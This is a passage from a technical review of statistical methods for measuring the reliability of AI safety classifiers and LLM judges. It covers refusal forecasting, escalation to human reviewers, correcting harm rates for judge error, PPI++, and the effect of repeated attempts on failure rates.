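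| Model | Accuracy | ECE (points) | Accuracy when confidence was 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.7% | 1.7 | 98.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.0% | 4.8 | 96.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.9% | 9.5 | 89.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 80.0% | 21.6 | 76.3% |

Llama's most confident forecasts were less accurate than its forecasts overall, so reviewing only its less confident forecasts would have been counterproductive. It distinguished future refusals from future answers well (*d′* = 3.29) but predicted refusal too often.

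Accuracy was much lower near the boundary between answering and refusing. It ranged from 56% for Llama to 78% for Sonnet 4.5 on requests that a model refused 20% to 40% of the time, and from 67% to 79% on requests refused 60% to 80% of the time.

The design makes some of this drop unavoidable. Each model normally gave three responses per request, one for each wording, so on a boundary request one response differed from the other two. A model that forecast the same response for all three wordings could be right at most two-thirds of the time. The two Claude models scored at least 75%, which suggests their forecasts partly tracked the effect of wording.

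Gondil also found almost no requests with a refusal rate between 40% and 60%, and concluded that model behaviour is rarely ambiguous. But three responses can only give a refusal rate of 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, so Gondil could hardly have found any. Collecting many responses to each wording would test the claim.

The intended harm levels did not match the models' behaviour. Gondil reports that the models refused 0.3% of "borderline" requests and 57% of "likely harmful" ones. Sonnet 4's forecasts were accordingly wrong more often for "likely harmful" requests (20.7%) than for "borderline" ones (9.0%).

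The results also depend on what counts as a refusal. The main analysis counted partial refusals as refusals. Counting only full refusals lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy from 88.9% to 56.8%, while Llama's barely changed.

### Learning when to escalate

A developer can train a second model to combine several signals instead of choosing one. Bachar and colleagues, most of whom work at the company Zefr, did this for the moderation models that could also answer "inconclusive". They used a regression to predict whether each verdict was right, based on the token probabilities, the model's stated confidence and any "inconclusive" answer. If a verdict's predicted chance of being right falls below a cut-off, the system sends it to a person. Asking the models to reason before answering inflated their confidence and harmed calibration.

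On the text dataset, the combined score separated right verdicts from wrong ones better than the best single signal did for all seven models tested. AUROC, here the chance that a right verdict scores higher than a wrong one, rose from 0.84 to 0.93 for GPT-4o-mini but by only 0.002 for GPT-4o. On a dataset of videos in 12 languages, AUROC rose for three of nine models and fell for the other six.

Bachar and colleagues also report large savings, but their cost formula exaggerates them. It adds the cost of every error the system misses and also subtracts the cost of every error it catches, which counts each catch twice. The table compares their figures for GPT-4o-mini on text with a simpler total, the cost of reviews plus the cost of missed errors. The missed errors and simpler totals are calculated from the published figures, assuming, as the paper does, that a review costs 64% as much as an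 error and that reviewers are always right.

| Policy | Verdicts reviewed | Errors missed | Published cost | Reviews plus missed errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 150 | $127 | $127 |
| Best single signal | 331 | about 47 | $132 | about $219 |
| Combined signals | 148 | about 50 | $38 | about $123 |

The combined score does much better than a single signal, because it catches almost as many errors with fewer than half the reviews. But it saves only about 3% compared with no review. For GPT-4o and GPT-4.1-mini, the same calculation gives about $130 and $143, which is more than the cost of no review. When a review costs 64% as much as an error, escalation saves money only if more than 64% of the escalated verdicts are wrong. If a review cost only 20% as much as an error, the combined policy in the table would cost about $67. The researchers chose the cut-offs to suit their formula,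 so other cut-offs might save more.

A learned score can also lose its calibration on new kinds of request. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) trained separate models to predict whether a guard's verdicts were right, then tested them on datasets left out of training. Across 13 safety and security datasets, the best combination of predictor and guard had an average AUROC of 0.78 but an ECE of 20.6 points. Such scores can help a developer choose which verdicts to review first, but the developer would need labelled examples from the new traffic to estimate how many of the remaining verdicts are wrong.

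## Using the results in safety evaluations

To learn why a classifier's verdicts change and how to fix the problem, a developer needs to run an experiment on selected requests. If the developer also uses the classifier as a judge, to measure how often a model gives harmful responses, they need to correct the result for the judge's errors.

### A protocol for diagnosing a classifier

The developer first chooses requests, for example 40 plainly harmless, 40 borderline and 40 plainly harmful. People should sort them under the written policy without seeing the classifier's labels. The developer then sets aside half of each group for a final test.

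Next, the developer writes each request in four equivalent wordings and runs each wording ten times, or more if rare verdicts matter. The developer then repeats every run with the answer labels swapped. At ten runs per wording, this makes 80 runs per request, or 9,600 for all 120 requests.

Reviewers who have the policy and the relevant facts then label a subset, which should contain the borderline requests and a random sample of the clear ones. If reviewers saw only the requests whose verdicts changed, they would miss the ones the classifier gets wrong every time.

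The developer can now fit models to the first half of the requests, starting with a single flag rate for all requests, then adding a rate that rises with severity, then shifts for wording and label order, and finally asymptotes. Each addition is worth keeping only if it improves predictions for the second half. If a classifier flags 5%, 50% and 95% of runs in the three severity groups, predicting 50% for every request gives a log-loss of 0.69, and using the group rates lowers it to 0.36. If the classifier were guessing, adding severity would not improve the predictions.

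The held-out half must consist of whole requests, each with all its runs. If the developer held out random runs instead, the model could predict them well just by storing each request's flag rate, and the test would give little evidence of how well it predicts new requests.

The table links the patterns this experiment can produce to their causes and remedies.

| Pattern | Likely cause | What else could explain it | Remedy |
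|---|---|---|---|
| Steady within each wording, different between wordings | Inconsistency | The rewording changed the meaning | Fix the prompt or policy text, then keep one wording |
| Verdict follows a label's name or position | Preference for an answer | The swap changed the question | Fix the prompt, or average over both label orders |
| Mixed on borderline requests, and informed reviewers disagree | Contested request | Reviewers misread the request or lacked a fact | Decide the policy, and allow abstention until then |
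| Mixed, but reviewers agree and an added fact settles the verdict | Missing knowledge | The added words sounded alarming | Supply the knowledge |
| Mixed, reviewers agree, and neither facts nor rules help | Noise near the threshold | The classifier did not apply the added text | Allow abstention and send these cases to a person |
| Same flag rate at every severity | Guessing | A parsing fault or an unsuitable answer format | Fix the parser and format, then replace the classifier if the pattern remains |
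| Steady, but reviewers agree that it is wrong | Learned error or missing knowledge | The reviewers applied a different policy | Supply the rule or fact, or replace the classifier |

Parsing faults are easy to rule out, so it makes sense to check for them first. After any fix, the developer should rerun the test and check accuracy as well as consistency.

### Correcting a measured harm rate

Suppose a judge flags 8% of a model's responses as harmful. Human labels show that the judge flags 90% of harmful responses, which is its sensitivity, and clears 96% of harmless ones, which is its specificity. If θ is the true harm rate, *q*<sub>1</sub> the sensitivity and *q*<sub>0</sub> the specificity, the expected flag rate is

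$$p = q_1\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta)$$

The first term counts harmful responses that the judge catches, and the second counts its false alarms. Solving for θ gives

$$\theta = \frac{p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1} = \frac{0.08+0.96-1}{0.90+0.96-1} \approx 4.7\%$$

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives this derivation and traces the formula to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 for screening tests. Of 10,000 responses, about 465 would be harmful, and the judge would flag 419 of them. It would also flag 381 of the 9,535 harmless responses, so nearly half of its flags would be false. This judge overstates harm rates below about 29% and understates higher ones.

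Real judges can be much worse. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared four judges with human labels on 596 completions. Its figures imply that humans labeled about 45% of the completions harmful, while the classifier supplied with HarmBench flagged 53%, Phi-3.5-mini 36%, Qwen2.5-7B 8% and Qwen2.5-3B 3%. The correction is of little use for Qwen2.5-3B. Its sensitivity and specificity sum to only about 1.05, so the formula divides by about 0.05 and magnifies sampling errors about twentyfold.

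The corrected rate also needs an interval that allows for uncertainty in the judge's error rates. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give one based on the variance

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta) \approx \frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\dfrac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \theta^2\dfrac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}}{(q_0+q_1-1)^2}$$

Here *n* is the number of responses that the judge labelled, and *m*<sub>0</sub> and *m*<sub>1</sub> are the numbers of harmless and harmful responses that people labelled. Lee and colleagues also adjust the counts slightly for small samples. With 1,000 judged responses and 100 human labels of each kind, their 95% interval for the example runs from 0% to 8.7%. With 1,000 harmless labels instead of 100, it runs from 2.3% to 7.2%. Harmless labels matter more here because 95% of the responses are harmless, and any of these can produce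 a false alarm.

The harmful examples must include some responses that the judge did not flag, because its sensitivity on flagged responses is 100% by construction. The human labels must also be a sensible standard. Lee and colleagues assume that people agree or have a rule for settling disagreements, so a developer whose labelers disagree on many responses must first choose such a rule.

### When human labels are enough

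If people are labelling responses anyway, they could measure the harm rate without a judge. The table compares three methods in the example, assuming that people label 1,000 randomly chosen responses and the judge labels a very large number.

| Method | Standard error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0.67 |
| Judge's flag rate, corrected for sensitivity and specificity | 0.74 |
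| PPI++ | 0.50 |

The corrected judge does worse than the human labels it depends on. Lee and colleagues found the same for all seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two answers. On AlpacaEval, however, the corrected GPT-4.1-mini judge did better than human labels alone. If a judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85% for the correction to help, even when half the responses are harmful. When 4.7% are harmful, both must exceed about 96%.

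PPI++ starts from the harm rate in the human-labelled sample and uses the judge only to adjust it:

$$\hat\theta = \bar Y + \lambda\,(\hat p_{\text{all}} - \hat p_{\text{labelled}})$$

*Ȳ* is the share of the sample that people called harmful, and the term in brackets is the difference between the judge's flag rates on all responses and on the sample. The weight λ minimises the variance of the estimate. It is about 0.52 in the example and approaches zero when the judge's flags don't help predict people's labels, so a bad judge adds little error to the estimate.

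PPI++ normally needs a new human-labelled sample for every model tested. The sensitivity correction needs less labelling because a developer can reuse the judge's error rates from one model on another, even if the models' harm rates differ. This works only if the judge is equally accurate on both models' responses. Suppose two models both have a true harm rate of 4.7%, but the judge's specificity is only 92% on the second model's responses, perhaps because that model discusses dangers at length before declining. The judge flags 11.8% of the second model's responses. Correcting that figure with the first model's error rates gives 9.1%, so the second model looks about twice as harmful as the first.

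*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports an extreme case with biology questions. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, and Mistral Large was the judge. The corrected estimate, which used the same judge error rates for both models, put Gemma 33 points behind, with an interval of 19 to 49 points. The uncorrected estimate put Gemma 13 points behind. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead, at 14 to 15 points. The judge was close to useless on Gemma's answers, where its sensitivity and specificity added up to 1.09, compared with 1.38 on Qwen's.

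### Estimating errors from repeats alone

Collecting human labels is expensive, so it is tempting to infer a classifier's error rates from its repeated verdicts. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *From Stochasticity to Signal*, propose a Bayesian latent-state model for doing this with customer-service calls, and it would work the same way for harm. Each request has an unobserved true state, harmful or harmless. Each run misses a harmful request with probability ε<sub>1</sub> and flags a harmless one with probability ε<sub>0</sub>. If a share θ of requests is harmful, the probability of *k* flags in *N* runs is

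$$P(k) = \binom{N}{k}\Bigl[\theta(1-\varepsilon_1)^k\varepsilon_1^{N-k} + (1-\theta)\,\varepsilon_0^k(1-\varepsilon_0)^{N-k}\Bigr]$$

The method combines the counts for all requests with prior distributions to estimate θ and both error rates. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that each request is harmful. Suppose 10% of requests are harmful, and the model misses 10% of harmful requests (ε<sub>1</sub>) and flags 15% of harmless ones (ε<sub>0</sub>). A request flagged in three of five runs then has a 25% chance of being harmful, although a majority vote would classify it as harmful. With four flags, the chance is 94%.

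In a simulation with five verdicts per call, the model's probabilities had a correlation of 0.96 with the true states, compared with 0.92 for majority votes. But Zhang and Martinez generated those verdicts with independent errors, as the model assumes, so the simulation can't show whether real classifiers' errors are independent.

The latent-state model gives wrong estimates when a classifier repeats its mistakes. For example, suppose a classifier is run five times on 1,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. In every run it misses the same 20 harmful requests, because they contain trade names it doesn't recognise, and flags the same 45 harmless ones. All five runs therefore flag the same 125 requests. The latent-state model would estimate that 12.5% of requests are harmful and that the classifier almost never errs. In fact 10% are harmful, the miss rate is 20% and the false-alarm rate is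 5%. More runs would make the wrong estimates look more certain.

Evidence from other judging tasks suggests this problem is common. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) had judges repeatedly pick the better of two answers. The correlation between the same judge's errors across repeats was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. At a correlation of 0.95, five votes carry about as much information as 1.04 independent ones. Five votes by the smallest Qwen3 model raised its accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%.

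The latent-state model also needs a rule for deciding which of its two groups is the harmful one. Zhang and Martinez decide this by assuming that both error rates are below 50%. That assumption would be false for two of the judges in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, which missed 83% and 94% of the harmful completions.

An extension of the model lets the error rates rise with a difficulty rating, which the classifier itself can provide. This would help with requests that the classifier rates as difficult, but a classifier that mistakes a fumigant for a cleaning product would probably rate the request as easy.

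A modest number of human labels can test the independence assumption. If each run independently misses 20% of harmful requests, all five runs will miss only about 0.03% of them. If people find that all five runs missed even 5% of the harmful requests, the errors are not independent, and the developer should estimate the error rates from human labels instead.

Using several different judges helps less than using the same number of independent judges would. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine was equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges, and that all nine were wrong on 5.1% of items. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 300 pairs of responses from the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF. The three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 68% of the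 time, compared with 71% for the average single judge.

Some of these shared errors may come from mistakes in the reference labels. If 5% of the labels are wrong and judges err independently on 4% of items, their measured errors will correlate at about 0.51. Hossain and colleagues report 0.56 for the same three judges on RewardBench, where the judges were 91% to 93% accurate. The researchers flipped up to 10% of the labels to test the effect of label errors, and the correlation barely changed. But they describe this test for the main panel of open-weight judges. Those judges were wrong on more than a third of the items, so a few bad labels could make little difference.

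### Testing a limit on the failure rate

Sometimes a developer needs a decision more than an estimate, for example whether the harm rate is below 8%. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, provide a test for this. It assumes that the true rate is at or above the limit α and certifies the model only if the judge's flag rate is too low for that to be plausible. A small human-labelled set supplies the judge's sensitivity and specificity, and these convert the limit into the flag rate expected from a model exactly at the limit:

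$$\alpha' = (1-q_0) + (q_0+q_1-1)\,\alpha$$

For the example judge, a harm rate of 8% corresponds to a flag rate of 10.9%. The test then subtracts a margin for sampling error. To keep the chance of certifying an unsafe model near 5%, the flag rate must be below

$$\alpha' - 1.645\sqrt{\frac{\alpha'(1-\alpha')}{n} + \alpha^2\frac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1} + (1-\alpha)^2\frac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0}}$$

With 10,000 judged responses and 500 human labels, 23 of them harmful, the cutoff is 9.2%. A model with a flag rate of 8% would pass. The cutoff becomes stricter with fewer human labels because the last two terms grow.

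Feng and colleagues describe the 5% error rate as strictly controlled, but their theorem allows an additional error that shrinks with the square root of the sample sizes. This extra error may matter with only 23 harmful examples. They warn that the approximation can be poor when failures are rare or the human-labelled set is very small. The formula also fails if the judge makes no mistakes on the labelled set, because it then treats the judge's error rates as known exactly.

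The alternative is to test the human labels directly and ignore the judge. With large samples, the judge-based test is more likely to certify a safe model only if

$$(q_0+q_1-1)^2 > \frac{\alpha^2\dfrac{q_1(1-q_1)}{R} + (1-\alpha)^2\dfrac{q_0(1-q_0)}{1-R}}{R(1-R)}$$

where *R* is the model's true failure rate. In the example the left side is 0.74 and the right side is 1.05, so direct testing is better. With 500 human labels, it would certify this model about 92% of the time and the judge-based test about 89%. The judge would need a false-alarm rate below roughly 2.5%, instead of 4%, to be worth using. At 1%, the judge-based test would certify the model more than 99% of the time.

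In experiments on toxic comments, hate speech and chatbot responses, the judge-based test did much better than direct testing when the judge was capable. Tests based on prediction-powered inference, the family of methods that includes PPI++, usually did even better.

### Average rates and repeated attempts

A harm rate averaged over single runs estimates how often a model fails when each user asks once, but it understates the risk from a user who repeats the request. If a model has a 2% chance of failing on each independent run, the chance of at least one failure in 50 runs is 1 − 0.98<sup>50</sup>, or about 64%.

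The share of requests that fail at least once in *N* runs depends on how the failures are spread over requests, so the average failure rate isn't enough to calculate it. If request *j* fails with probability *p<sub>j</sub>*, the expected share is the average of 1 − (1 − *p<sub>j</sub>*)<sup>*N*</sup> over all requests. The three models in the table have the same average failure rate.

| How failures are spread | Average failure rate | Requests that fail at least once in 50 runs |
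|---|---|---|
| Every request fails in 2% of runs | 2% | 64% |
| 10% of requests fail in 20% of runs, and the rest never fail | 2% | 10% |
| 2% of requests always fail, and the rest never fail | 2% | 2% |

Running each request 50 times measures the last column directly, but it can still understate the risk because an attacker can also reword the request between attempts.

The judge's false alarms also accumulate over repeated attempts. A judge with a specificity of 96% has an 87% chance of flagging at least one of 50 harmless responses if its errors are independent. If an evaluation counts an attack as successful after any flag, the attack will therefore appear to succeed against almost any model, given enough attempts.

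*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) used human labels to check a judge's verdicts on responses to attacks on four open models. One attack, Best-of-N, tries up to 10,000 altered versions of a request. Based on the judge's flags, it had the highest success rate of the attacks on Gemma-3-1B. The researchers then multiplied each attack's rate by the share of the judge's flags that were correct for that attack (its precision), and Best-of-N had the lowest rate.

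Those corrected rates are rough because multiplying by precision removes false alarms but doesn't add back the harmful responses that a judge misses. The researchers labelled only the responses their screening judge flagged, so they couldn't measure how many harmful ones it missed. By their counts, 1,437 of the 6,642 labelled responses (22%) were harmful, though the paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless. Its finding that safety judges barely beat chance also comes from these flagged responses, which are probably harder to judge than ordinary ones.

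The paper recommends collecting several flagged responses for each request instead of stopping at the first. This helps only if the false alarms are independent. Otherwise, a person should read the responses.

Majority voting can hide rare failures. If a model gives a harmful response to a request in 2% of runs, harmful responses will be the majority in about one in 13,000 sets of five runs. An evaluation that records only the majority label would rate the model safe on that request, even though one in fifty users who send it would receive a harmful response. Voting over several judge labels for the same response is more defensible, because it reduces random error in the judge without discarding any of the model's behaviour. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that recovering a judge's own 50-run verdict with 95% probability took 11 votes on average, but that verdict may itself be wrong.

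Voting can also make a deployed classifier less safe. If a guard model flags a certain harmful request in 40% of runs, a majority vote over five runs flags it only 32% of the time, and more votes lower this further. Developers should test the classifier and report results using the method planned for the product, whether voting or a single verdict.

### What a report should disclose

Evaluators should say whether they measured refusals, harm in responses or labels for requests, and under what policy. They should also state who chose the requests and how many were harmless, borderline and harmful. Readers also need the model version, hosting company, sampling settings, full prompt, label order and number of repeats.

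An evaluation report should give the number of unreadable outputs and explain how the parser handled them. In a study by Yang and colleagues, debate between two judges appeared to raise accuracy by up to 31.7 percentage points. But their program recorded an unreadable first answer as "A" and did not log when this happened, so they could not tell how much of the gain came from debate.

For any flip rate, readers need the exact definition, the number of runs and the rate at which identical reruns disagree.

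A report should give a judge's measured harm rate before and after correction, along with the judge's sensitivity and specificity, an interval for each, and the numbers of harmful and harmless responses that people labelled. When a report compares models, Fiedler recommends giving the judge's accuracy on each model, with an interval for the difference. If the judge is weak or its accuracy differs widely between models, the report should make a weaker claim.

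Confidence intervals should treat each request as one observation, however many votes it received. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew sets of 100 response pairs and had ten judges vote on each pair. In 28% of the sets for one category, a test that counted every vote separately found a significant difference, but a test that counted each pair once did not.

A safety evaluation should report the average failure rate, the share of requests with at least one failure, and the number of attempts per request used to calculate this share. It should also publish the individual verdicts from before any voting, so that readers can find rare failures and recalculate the share for a different number of attempts.
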